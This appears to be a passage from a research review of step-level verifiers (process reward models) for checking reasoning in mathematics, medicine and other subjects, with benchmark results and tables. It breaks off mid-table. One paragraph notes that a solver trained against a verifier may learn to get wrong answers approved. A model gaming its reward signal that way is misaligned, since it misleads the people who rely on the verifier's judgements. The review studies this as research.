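A different training method shows that written step verdicts can be accurate without step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a model write a check, then a verdict on each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. They rewarded the model only when that final verdict was right. The model produced several responses for each solution, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely, including their step verdicts. The method uses no consensus filter.

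With only 3,200 labeled solutions, this training raised the ProcessBench F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2 and that of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7. Fan and colleagues also trained a discriminative step verifier from the Instruct model. They estimated the step labels from how often a solver could finish a partial solution correctly. This verifier scored 61.7, slightly below the same model when it was only prompted to check.

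Fan and colleagues also report 77.6 for the 32-billion-parameter GenPRM and 59.1 for the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM, but these have different base models. The ThinkPRM figure is also doubtful, because Fan and colleagues give the model 53.9 and 52.9 on the two olympiad-level sets, while Khalifa and colleagues reported 87.3 and 85.7. The two groups probably ran or scored the model differently.

These results suggest that step labels and filtering limited Lee and colleagues' generative step verifier more than the step-by-step format did. But the results come from mathematics, and reinforcement learning may have advantages over imitation unrelated to labels. Lee and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning in their comparison.

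Fan and colleagues also derive a condition under which training on outcomes should teach a model to check steps. Let Y be the true step labels, D the true outcome (right or wrong), Z the written check, and R what the model has computed before writing. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much information the check adds to R about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model writes anything. H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate Pₑ on outcomes. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if every step label were known.

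Suppose the initial uncertainty is 0.9 bits and the model misjudges 10% of outcomes, which makes the second term 0.47 bits. If the step labels leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the check must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. If they leave 0.5 bits, the bound is negative, so it doesn't require the check to contain any information about the steps.

The last term should be small for solutions that are mostly calculation and larger in subjects where solvers often recover from mistakes or guess the right multiple-choice answer after faulty reasoning. In those subjects, a verifier might learn to judge answers well without learning to find wrong steps.

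Fan and colleagues found smaller gains on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over several turns and a single step may only loosely determine success. On a benchmark of such tasks, the share of cases in which the verifier located the first error rose from 42.5% to 45.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 43.7% to 49.1% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose by 4.5 points on average but fell by 3.2 points on questions that require searching for information.

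### Step verdicts with and without written reasons

Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning more directly, though only in mathematics. They trained two step verifiers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 checks each. One learned to write a reason before each step's verdict, and the other to write only the verdicts. They call both verifiers generative, but the second is closer to a discriminative label-token verifier because it writes no reasoning.

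The verifier without reasons was better at finding errors. With labels from the 16-check vote, it scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, against 65.7 for the verifier that wrote reasons. It also scored higher with each of the other five ways of producing training checks. Its lead was largest, 63.9 against 59.8, when the training data came from a single check of each solution. Writing reasons may therefore hurt when the reasons in the training data are often bad, because the verifier learns to imitate them in full.

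The order reversed when Rahman and colleagues used the verifiers as rewards for training a solver. The solver averaged 41.1% on three mathematics benchmarks when trained with the verifier that wrote reasons, 34.0% with the one that wrote only step verdicts, and 33.5% with one that gave a single verdict on the answer. When the solver gave its most likely answer to each question on six benchmarks, the gap between the two step verifiers was smaller, at 47.4% against 44.1%.

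In this comparison the solver received only a number based on the final verdict, so it did not see the written reasons that Rahman and colleagues say give richer feedback. A more likely explanation is that the verdicts were more reliable during training. As a solver learns, its solutions become less like those the verifier trained on, and it may find ways to get wrong answers approved. A verifier that works through its reasons may be harder to mislead. Mahan and colleagues found a similar pattern in preference models, where the model that wrote out its reasons did worse on familiar comparisons but better on unfamiliar reasoning questions.

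The base model may also have mattered. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is not a reasoning model, but Khalifa and colleagues started from reasoning models, as did Lee and colleagues. A model with less practice in reasoning has more to learn from the written checks, and Rahman and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might make better verifiers of this kind.

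## Finding the wrong step in medicine and other subjects

In Lee and colleagues' test on MedQA, the verifier chooses among finished answers. A verifier can do well on a test like this by recognizing the right option, even if it finds no mistakes in the other solutions.

Labelled steps make this shortcut less useful. In one example from *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a solution cites an invented blood test result, relies on it in two later steps, and still reaches the correct diagnosis. A verifier that only recognized the correct diagnosis would accept every step.

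A verifier can be good at finding the wrong step but bad at choosing among solutions. Zheng and colleagues (not the ProcessBench team) trained a discriminative step verifier that flagged the first wrong step in 92% of faulty medical solutions. For each of three solvers, they also used it to choose among 64 solutions to each question in two medical exams. Best-of-N did worse than a plain majority vote in five of the six combinations of solver and exam. A weighted vote did better than the majority vote in all six, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

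Answer keys can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them. On these questions, a verifier that correctly rejects the reference answer loses credit. The study therefore labels individual steps in 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 of the questions.

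### A small classifier on unfamiliar tasks

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) ran an early transfer test with labelled steps in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 solutions that PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google language model, wrote for five kinds of task: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing nested brackets in the right order. None of these tasks requires expert knowledge, so missing facts can't explain much of a verifier's failure.

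PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, was trained as a classifier to locate the first mistake in four of the five tasks, without writing any reasoning, and then tested on the fifth. Each task was held out in turn. Otter was more accurate on four of the five than Unicorn prompted with three examples.

In that comparison, Unicorn had to name the first wrong step immediately. Tyen and colleagues also report its accuracy when it judged each step separately, with and without a written check of the step.

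| Held-out task | Small classifier | Unicorn, one reply per solution | Unicorn, one verdict per step | Unicorn, written check of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3 | 11.7 | 16.3 | 14.0 |
| Tracking objects | 37.7 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 55.7 |
| Logical deduction | 6.0 | 6.7 | 38.0 | 12.0 |
| Arithmetic | 26.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 23.7 |
| Nested brackets | 33.6 | 11.0 | 14.4 | 17.9 |

On three of the five tasks, the classifier beats Unicorn's best prompt for that task, but it does very badly on logical deduction. Some of what it learned from training on other tasks carried over, but unevenly. Its accuracy also stayed well below the 60% to 70% that Tyen and colleagues estimate a verifier needs before its flags reliably help a solver correct itself.

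Writing helped most with tracking objects, where it also raised GPT-4's accuracy from 65.3% to 90.7%. The argument about extra computation predicts a gain here because the task resembles the earlier rotation problem. In logical deduction, however, writing cut GPT-4's accuracy from 67.7% to 10.3%. When the models produced more text, they also flagged more mistake-free solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra output gives a model another chance to report an error.

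### Science, code and long solutions

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of test to expert subjects. Its 5,975 labelled solutions cover mathematics, medicine, biology, physics, chemistry, logic and coding. A prompted language model has to decide whether each solution is correct and, if not, locate the first error and explain it. An explanation counts only when the location is right, which limits the credit for lucky guesses. However, another language model grades the explanations.

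The share of correct solutions varies widely, from 16.2% in mathematics to 59.6% in biology. A model that rejected everything would therefore judge 84% of the mathematics solutions correctly. To avoid rewarding this, Zeng and colleagues score the overall verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and FN are the numbers of faulty solutions the model rejects and accepts, and TN and FP are the numbers of correct solutions it accepts and rejects. An MCC of 0 means the model's verdicts are no better than chance. Suppose a model rejects 54 of 60 faulty solutions but also 28 of 40 correct ones. It is right 66% of the time, but its MCC is only about 0.26, because it rejects most solutions whether or not they are faulty.

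Many of the models Zeng and colleagues tested could answer questions but struggled to find errors in solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did far better than the others. Different models did best at different kinds of reasoning, which they take as evidence that improving a model in one subject does not necessarily improve it broadly.

Reasoning models lost this advantage on DeltaBench, a dataset of much longer solutions that He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* It contains 1,236 solutions by reasoning models, with an average of 4,418 tokens divided into 16 sections. A verifier has to find every wrong section. o1-preview had an F1 of 27.0, while GPT-4o-mini, a small model without o1-preview's extended reasoning, reached 37.8.

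Solution length may explain part of the difference, since most MR-Ben solutions have only five to seven steps. In DeltaBench, the prompted models did worse as solutions grew longer. The discriminative step verifiers' scores changed less with length but were lower overall. Lee and colleagues similarly found that longer solutions hurt their generative step verifier more than their discriminative one.

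DeltaBench also allows a rough comparison between step verifiers trained on mathematics and prompted general models of about the same size, broken down by subject. The table gives F1 scores, with physics, chemistry and biology grouped as science.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Science | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, discriminative | 29.6 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 11.6 | 25.9 | 29.9 | 15.2 |
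| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek, discriminative | 12.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 18.1 | 32.2 | 27.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 37.6 | 43.1 | 45.5 | 42.2 |

The Qwen step verifier scores 18 points higher than its prompted relative in mathematics, but only 1 point higher in science and 2 points lower in code. The Llama step verifier scores lower than its relative in every subject, by 6 points in mathematics and 21 in code. In both pairs, training on mathematics seems to help less in science and least in code. The pairs differ on general reasoning, where the Qwen verifier scores 19 points higher than its relative and the Llama verifier scores 17 points lower. The Qwen comparison is imperfect because its step verifier came from a model specialized in mathematics.

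Almost every prompted model scored higher in science than in mathematics, so the Qwen verifier's higher raw F1 in science does not by itself show perfect transfer. Comparing a verifier with a similar model on the same solutions corrects for differences in difficulty between subjects.

### The choice of threshold in DeltaBench

A discriminative verifier returns scores, so someone has to choose a threshold below which a section counts as wrong. He et al. set it at the verifier's average score minus one standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about 16% of sections, however many were wrong.

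They also tested the verifiers without a threshold, measuring how often the lowest-scoring section of each solution was wrong. It was wrong in 31.9% of cases for the small Skywork verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and in 12.6% for the Llama verifier. But with the threshold, the Skywork verifier's F1 was only 3.1, compared with 12.0 for the Llama verifier, so applying the threshold lost useful information in the Skywork verifier's scores.

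He et al. consider the rankings from the two methods quite similar. The strongest verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, came first in both, but the Skywork and Llama verifiers swapped places. A low F1 in a new subject can therefore mean that the verifier's scores moved up or down, even if it still ranks wrong steps below correct ones.

### Errors that depend on outside facts

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer dataset of 3,595 solutions by 15 language models in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution and classified the error. The table gives the percentage of errors of each kind in the sciences and in deductive logic.

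| Subject | False outside knowledge | Contradicts the question | Calculation | Invalid inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 43.5 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 26.2 |
| Computer science | 27.1 | 21.1 | 3.0 | 39.2 |
| Physics | 19.6 | 12.3 | 18.4 | 44.1 |
| Chemistry | 13.0 | 9.7 | 46.5 | 28.6 |
| Deductive logic | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 85.7 |

These shares suggest roughly how many errors a verifier could catch with a general checking skill. Nearly half the errors in chemistry are calculation errors, and a verifier trained on mathematics should be able to redo those calculations. In biology, the largest group is false claims about the world, like the protamine step in the earlier medical example.

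Sun and colleagues tested 13 step verifiers, all but two trained only on mathematics, and a group of prompted general-purpose models. Both groups found errors much less reliably in medicine and the other subjects than in mathematics. The step verifiers tended to miss errors, while the general-purpose models tended to flag correct steps.

Missing facts can't explain the step verifiers' trouble with logic, because four of the five kinds of logic problem contained no errors of outside knowledge. If training on mathematics taught a checking skill that worked wherever an error was visible in the text, these problems should have been among the easiest to transfer to. The solutions may still be unfamiliar in other ways, such as length. Those in deductive logic average 21 steps, compared with about 7 in ProcessBench.

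Sun and colleagues reduced the threshold problem for verifiers that score each step. In every subject, they picked the threshold with the best F1 on 40 labelled solutions, half of them faulty. This helps those verifiers somewhat with a new subject, but not reliably, because an accuracy measured on 20 solutions has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

### How MedPRMBench was built

MedPRMBench is the largest of these tests and the only one devoted to medicine. Zheng and colleagues released it in April 2026 and have since revised it. They began with questions from seven medical datasets and correct solutions written by either experts or language models. Language models then inserted errors of 14 types, and 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a correct solution and a faulty one, and nearly 114,000 step labels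 in total.

One faulty solution concerns a 37-year-old man with jaw pain and a lesion 3.5 mm across. One inserted step applies a pattern of symptoms seen in children to this adult patient. Another changes 3.5 mm to 3.5 cm and concludes that the lesion is too large for the most likely diagnosis. Anyone can spot the unit error, but spotting the first error requires some medical knowledge and attention to the patient's age.

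Other types of error include false medical facts, invented test results, skipped safety checks and incomplete lists of possible diagnoses. An unnecessary test also counts as an error. Training on mathematics probably doesn't prepare a verifier to flag this, because a redundant line in a proof is usually still correct.

The labels have some weaknesses. Two physicians who independently labelled the same 1,000 faulty solutions agreed on 84.7% of the steps. A physician's correction entered the dataset only if at least two of three language models supported it, and Zheng and colleagues dropped 1,600 of 14,982 candidate questions because their corrections failed this vote. In some of these, the physician may have had knowledge the models lacked, which would have made them especially useful for testing whether verifiers inherit gaps in knowledge. Some supposedly correct solutions are also odd, such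 as a published example in which two steps read only "Standard processing applied."

### Error recall and false alarms in medicine

Zheng and colleagues score each verifier by averaging two F1 scores over the steps of the faulty solutions:

PRMScore = ½ × F1(wrong steps) + ½ × F1(correct steps)

These are ordinary F1 scores, unlike the one used for ProcessBench. The positive class is wrong steps in the first score and correct steps in the second. The table also shows the two rates used to compute the score.

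| Verifier | PRMScore | Wrong steps flagged (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 73.7 | 82.5 | 69.1 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 39.0 | 85.7 | 15.9 |
| Meditron3-8B, prompted medical model | 46.8 | 9.7 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on mathematics | 62.7 | 31.7 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, trained on mathematics | 43.3 | 4.7 | 99.7 |
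| Qwen3-8B, trained on MedPRMBench | 86.6 | 75.7 | 95.2 |
| A verifier that accepts every step | 38.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.4 had the best score of the 20 prompted models. The open medical models averaged 54.8 and the open reasoning models 53.8. The discriminative verifier trained on the benchmark's own data scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.4, even though it found slightly fewer wrong steps. It scored higher because it rejected about one in twenty correct steps, while GPT-5.4 rejected about a quarter of them.

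Error recall is misleading on its own, as QwQ-32B's results show. It flagged a larger share of wrong steps than any other verifier in the table, but its PRMScore is almost the same as that of a verifier that accepts every step. The accept-everything score implies that about 37 of every 100 steps in the faulty solutions are wrong. QwQ-32B would flag about 32 of those 37, along with about 53 of the 63 correct steps. Most of its flags would therefore be false alarms, and anyone relying on it would have to recheck about 85 of every 100 steps.

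QwQ-32B may have been so strict because Zheng and colleagues required it to return only a plus or minus for each step, although it is a reasoning model that normally works through a problem at length. The other prompted models also returned bare labels, though some may have produced hidden reasoning first. The benchmark therefore measures how well various models judge medical steps, but it does not compare writing out a check with returning a score.

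Knowing medicine was not enough to judge the steps well. Zheng and colleagues also measured each prompted model's accuracy on MedQA questions. Across the eleven open models, the correlation between that accuracy and PRMScore was about −0.2. QwQ-32B answered 81% of the questions correctly. Sky-T1-32B-Flash answered 70% correctly but had the highest PRMScore of the open models, 65.4. This doesn't rule out the inherited-knowledge hypothesis, because differences in strictness could hide the effect of knowledge. Some models may also have lost marks on MedQA for not replying with a single letter.

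### What the medical verifier learned

The verifier trained on MedPRMBench found 97.5% of the steps with numerical errors but only 67.2% of those with false medical facts. It did worst on missing prerequisites, such as recommending a scan without first checking kidney function, and found 53.4% of them. This resembles the earlier example of the wrong dose and the wrong antidote, in that errors visible in the text were easier to find than errors that require knowing a fact or noticing an omission.

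Zheng and colleagues tested how much the verifier depends on examples of a particular error. They trained one version without any solutions containing skipped safety checks. A comparison version, trained on the same number of solutions but with most of the skipped-check examples kept, found 20.2 percentage points more of these errors. The difference was 10.1 points for false medical facts and 7.4 points for missing prerequisites. Examples of other medical errors were therefore a poor substitute for examples of skipped safety checks. If training on some medical errors doesn't fully prepare a verifier to find others, a verifier trained on mathematics should have even more trouble finding them.

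Some of the verifier's success may come from superficial cues. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it one step at a time, without the question or the rest of the solution. It reached a PRMScore of 67.6 on a set in which correct and wrong steps had the same lengths and positions, so inserted errors evidently tend to contain telltale wording. That score isn't directly comparable with the ones in the table because the steps were specially selected.

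In a second check, they replaced each question with another from the same dataset and left the solution unchanged. The solution now described the wrong patient, so a verifier that compared it with the case should have rejected many of the steps, but 96.7% of the verifier's verdicts stayed the same. The published figures imply that about 98% stayed the same on the correct solutions, where it had originally accepted almost every step. The verifier seems to judge most steps by their wording and their fit with neighbouring steps, and to make little use of the patient's details.

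Results on solutions by human experts don't remove this concern. The verifier found 81% of the wrong steps in faulty versions of expert solutions, compared with 69% in faulty versions of language models' solutions. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that corrupted machine-written text is easier to recognize. But the inserted errors were machine-written in both cases, and they might stand out more among an expert's sentences.

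### From mathematics to medicine

The best mathematics-trained verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reached a PRMScore of 62.7 on MedPRMBench. It found only 31.7% of the wrong steps, while the medically trained verifier found 75.7%. Both accepted about the same share of correct steps (94.5% for the Qwen verifier), so different thresholds for accepting a step can't explain most of that gap.

Two other mathematics-trained verifiers found far fewer wrong steps: 4.7% for the one trained on PRM800K and 5.5% for one built from Llama. Their PRMScores were only 4 to 5 points above that of a verifier that accepts everything. Zheng and colleagues tried six verifiers and report medical scores only for the three whose published ProcessBench results they could roughly reproduce, which makes a software problem less likely.

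Some of the failure reflects different definitions of an error. Numerical mistakes account for about 3% of the error labels in the test set, while false medical facts account for about 25% and redundant steps for about 10%. A verifier trained on mathematics was not trained to detect many of these error types. When it accepts an unnecessary scan, it may be correctly applying the rule it learned rather than lacking medical knowledge or checking skill.

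### From medicine to mathematics

Zheng and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction by training three base models on MedPRMBench and testing them on two mathematics benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench, without further training. ProcessBench contains mistakes that solvers made naturally, while the errors in PRMBench, like those in MedPRMBench, are inserted.

| Base model | MedPRMBench, PRMScore | ProcessBench, F1 | PRMBench, PRMScore |
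|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | – | 10.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 50.7 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.2 | 25.2 | 56.1 |

The trained Qwen3-8B verifier generates no text, and its verification training included no mathematical step labels. It still did better on each benchmark than six of nine verifiers trained on mathematics. This is strong evidence that a discriminative verifier can transfer to a distant subject. It also shows that the verifier learned more than the wording of inserted medical errors, because that wording would not help on ProcessBench.

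Zheng and colleagues call the transfer asymmetric because mathematics-trained verifiers missed most medical errors, while the medical verifier was competitive in mathematics. The asymmetry is smaller than this suggests, because they judge the mathematics-trained verifiers by the share of errors found but compare the medical verifier with others that also miss many errors. On the two benchmarks with inserted errors, the best mathematics-trained verifier scored 62.7 in medicine, and the medical verifier scored 64.3 in mathematics. The medical verifier found 24.7% of the wrong steps on PRMBench, compared with 31.7% found in the other direction. The benchmarks differ in difficulty and the verifiers have different base models, so these numbers can't show which direction is easier.

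### Better detection or a different threshold

The jump from 10.8 to 55.3 on ProcessBench also exaggerates how much the verifier learned about finding errors. Before training, Qwen3-8B tended to reject almost everything. On PRMBench, with the prompt that gave its better score, it flagged 92.1% of wrong steps but accepted only 17.9% of correct ones. Making such a model more lenient would raise its score even if it became no better at telling right steps from wrong ones. A developer can do this by lowering the threshold for accepting a step or by steering the model's internal state.

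To separate the two effects, Zheng and colleagues compared the models on PRMBench at the same leniency. They divided the solutions into five groups. For each group, they used the other four to choose a threshold at which the untrained model would accept correct steps as often as the trained one. Both then accepted about 98% of correct steps, but the trained model flagged 24.7% of wrong steps, while the untrained model flagged 7.6% or 8.5%, depending on the prompt.

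Medical training therefore roughly tripled the share of mathematical errors the verifier found at the same rate of false alarms, although it still missed three quarters of them. The chance that a randomly chosen correct step scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, a measure that needs no threshold, also rose from about 65% to 79%, where 50% would be guessing.

The comparison does not show that the gain came from medical content. The untrained model had never learned to express a judgement through the probability of a plus or minus sign, and training on steps from almost any subject might have taught it to. Zheng and colleagues make the same point. Training a version on the same number of labelled steps from another subject, such as history, would show how much of the gain came from medicine.

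### Why the base model matters

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored the highest of the three base models in medicine and by far the lowest in mathematics. It was trained on the same data as the Qwen models, with the same settings. If those data taught a checking skill that worked in any subject, the model that learned them best should not have transferred so badly to mathematics.

The most likely explanation is that the Qwen3 models had already learned much more mathematics. Even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored twice as high on ProcessBench as the Llama model, which is about twice its size. This matches the prediction of the inherited-knowledge hypothesis and the earlier evidence that verifiers did better on code when their base models had probably learned more about it. But each result comes from a single training run, and the shared settings may have suited Qwen better than Llama.

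Much of the improvement in mathematics from medical training may have come from the verifier learning to do in one pass what it could already do by writing out a check. Fan and colleagues prompted a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write a check, and it scored 63.8 on ProcessBench without any verification training. The Qwen3-8B verifier, which has twice as many parameters and was trained on labelled steps from 6,870 medical questions, scored 55.3 without writing. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models are different versions and the prompts differed.

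## Experiments that try to isolate a general checking skill

The medical verifier's gains in mathematics could have come from a general checking skill, from better use of knowledge already in its base model, or from accepting more steps. Some researchers have tried to separate these explanations by changing the labels used to train a verifier, the parts of a solution it receives, or its internal state while it runs.

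Higher best-of-N accuracy can't come from a shifted threshold alone, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. A verifier that became equally strict about every solution would still choose the same one. Higher accuracy under a weighted vote could come from such a shift, because lowering every score equally can change which answer wins. Suppose two solutions with answer A score 0.5 each and one with answer B scores 0.9. A wins by 1.0 to 0.9, but if every score drops by 0.2, B wins by 0.7 to 0.6.

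### Mathematics-trained verifiers on MMLU-Pro

*VersaPRM* reports how much two discriminative step verifiers trained on mathematics helped in other subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 solutions to each of about 150 questions per subject, and a weighted vote determined the answer. The gains below are in percentage points over a plain majority vote.

| Subject | Majority vote | Gain, Math-Shepherd verifier | Gain, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
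|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Law | 35.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| History | 49.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Both verifiers helped in physics and chemistry, where solutions involve a lot of calculation. In the last five subjects, most gains were equivalent to one question or less.

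VersaPRM began as LlamaPRM800K, a verifier made by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PRM800K, and was then trained on solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, it beat the majority vote by 7.9 points, compared with a 1.3-point gain for the Qwen verifier.

VersaPRM's developers also tried starting from the ordinary Llama model, without the PRM800K mathematics stage. That version was worse in mathematics but about as good in other subjects. If PRM800K taught a checking skill that works in any subject, the mathematics stage should have improved VersaPRM in law and history too, unless the multi-subject data taught the same skill on its own. A version built on a mathematics-specialized Qwen model did worse, which the developers attribute to that model's limited general knowledge. Both results fit the inherited-knowledge hypothesis better than the hypothesis of a general checking skill.

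Another pair of runs compared equal amounts of training data, one set all from mathematics and the other from a random mix of subjects. The mixed data gave better results outside mathematics and slightly better results within it. Familiarity with the question format can't explain the difference, because both sets used MMLU-Pro questions. But the mixed data could have taught the verifier a general checking skill or the facts and standards of each subject.

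### How ContextPRM judges a step

In *ContextPRM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a verifier to follow the logic between steps instead of a subject's facts. Their verifier is discriminative, since it reads a step and returns the probability of a plus sign without writing a check.

One experiment started from LlamaPRM800K and the same solutions that VersaPRM trained on. GPT-4o-mini relabelled the steps, judging each one together with the step before it. The verifier gets only the question, the previous step and the step it is judging, instead of all the steps so far.

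A ten-step solution therefore becomes ten separate training examples, and the verifier can't use anything from further back unless the previous step repeats it.

Despite the stated aim, the labels still depend partly on factual accuracy. *ContextPRM* lists four reasons for marking a step bad: a factual or calculation error, a misreading of the question, a logical fallacy, and an irrelevant line of reasoning. The experiment therefore adds coherence to the usual criteria without isolating it. The new labels were also stricter than VersaPRM's, flagging an error in 24.7% of the solutions VersaPRM's had passed and placing the first error earlier in 57.0% of the others.

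### What ContextPRM gained

With a weighted vote, ContextPRM beat majority voting by an average of 6.5 points across nine MMLU-Pro subjects far from mathematics, including law, history and philosophy. VersaPRM gained 2.2 points, and verifiers trained only on mathematics gained 0.5. ContextPRM also had the largest gain under best-of-N, at 6.3 points over majority voting, so a shifted threshold can't explain its lead.

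The verifier's training solutions covered all 14 subjects, so none of the nine was new to it. The comparison with VersaPRM is still useful because both verifiers learned from the same solutions and started from the same model.

The result shows that a verifier can help in law or history without writing, but not whether writing would help more, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a generative verifier on the same data. With the same solver, Lee and colleagues' generative outcome verifier gained 12.5 points across all 14 subjects and ContextPRM gained 5.4, but ContextPRM had a smaller base model that was not trained for long reasoning.

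Zhang and colleagues also tested their two changes separately. In the nine subjects, the narrower input alone added 1.1 points to VersaPRM's accuracy, the new labels alone added 0.8, and both together added 4.3. With roughly 1,300 questions, the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points, so only the combined gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. The two changes may work better together because GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of steps, and a verifier that reads the same pairs has the information it needs to predict the new labels.

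The full method lost 2.2 points in mathematics. A loss would be expected if proofs and calculations often use results from several steps back. If step 2 establishes that x is negative and step 6 takes its square root, ContextPRM can't detect the conflict unless the question or step 5 mentions the sign.

### Training on one subject and testing on the others

The strongest evidence for a general skill comes from another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained versions of ContextPRM on one subject each and tested every version on all 14. Lee and colleagues had not done such broad testing in their single-subject runs. The psychology version gained 3.6 points on average over majority voting, the philosophy version 3.4 and the health version 2.9. VersaPRM, which was trained on all 14 subjects, gained 2.7. Psychology solutions contain few facts about chemistry or law, so the psychology version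 must have learned something else that was useful in other subjects.

Every version of the verifier learned from multiple-choice solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then judged more solutions by the same model, so it could have learned how that model writes when it is guessing rather than a general checking skill. Solutions from a different model would help to test this.

Zhang and colleagues give another explanation, that some subjects depend more on logic. They class psychology, philosophy and health as logic-intensive, and history and physics as knowledge-intensive. The history and physics versions gained only 1.2 and 1.7 points. The grouping is hard to defend, since physics solutions usually contain more derivation than health solutions. History also had far fewer training solutions than law, which may be enough to explain its small gain.

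### Errors that a coherence check misses

A check for coherence alone would accept any false claim that fits the question, such as "protamine reverses warfarin," and everything that follows from it.

ContextPRM caught some errors of this kind. In one health question, the solver wrote that the body needs biotin to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation, but the expected answer was riboflavin. Nothing in the question contradicts the solver's statement, yet ContextPRM scored it 0.01, while VersaPRM scored it 0.98. ContextPRM must have used knowledge about vitamins or some cue in the wording, so at least part of its gain may come from better use of facts the base model already had.

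In other cases, ContextPRM gave a high score to a false premise and low scores only to what followed. One solver claimed that a method of rating employees "eliminates statistical concerns about ipsative measurement", meaning scores that compare a person's traits only with one another, but the method tends to produce such scores. ContextPRM gave this opening claim 0.99 and the next step 0.14. In a law question about a fight, it gave 0.88 to a first step that overlooked the rule that people who act together can share liability. VersaPRM also missed both errors. Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate successes and failures, so the examples do not indicate how common either is.

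The labels may also have taught ContextPRM to recognize answers. Zhang and colleagues mark every step after the first bad one as incorrect, including a last line such as "The answer is (I)" that follows directly from the line before. A verifier can predict that label only by recognizing or guessing that the answer is wrong. ContextPRM probably didn't learn to do this well, because it scored the last line above 0.99 in 8 of the 13 published examples, all with wrong answers.

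Ordinary step verifiers rely heavily on coherence within a solution. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) removed the question from a mathematics verifier's input and had it choose among 16 solutions. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.1%, compared with 66.5% when the verifier had the question and 64.4% for a single solution. Most of the gain over a single solution came from the solutions alone, though many solutions restate the question. The scores changed much more when the question was kept but its numbers were altered, so the verifier reacted to a visible conflict. Without the question, it has little chance of rejecting a correct solution to the wrong problem.

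### Labels from formal logic

A cleaner way to look for a checking skill is to train on problems that contain almost no facts about the world. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with FoVer, a method described in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. They collected 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, from formal logic problems and from formal proofs about grade-school word problems. The programs Z3 and Isabelle labelled the steps, so the labels don't rely on human or language-model judgements.

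To check a logic step, Z3 tests whether the premises can be true while the conclusion is false. If they can't, the step is valid. Suppose a solver concludes C from B and "A implies B". Both premises hold when A and B are true and C is false, so Z3 marks the step wrong. The step is wrong even if C follows from other premises in the problem, because the solver didn't cite them.

Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to output "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, without writing a check. They compared each verifier with its own untrained base model on seven candidate solutions per question. The tests included:

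- ANLI and HANS, which ask whether one sentence follows from another.
- The non-mathematical part of MMLU-Pro.
- Puzzles about schedules, swapped objects and alphabetical order.

| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 26.4 | 30.0 | 32.4 | 30.8 |
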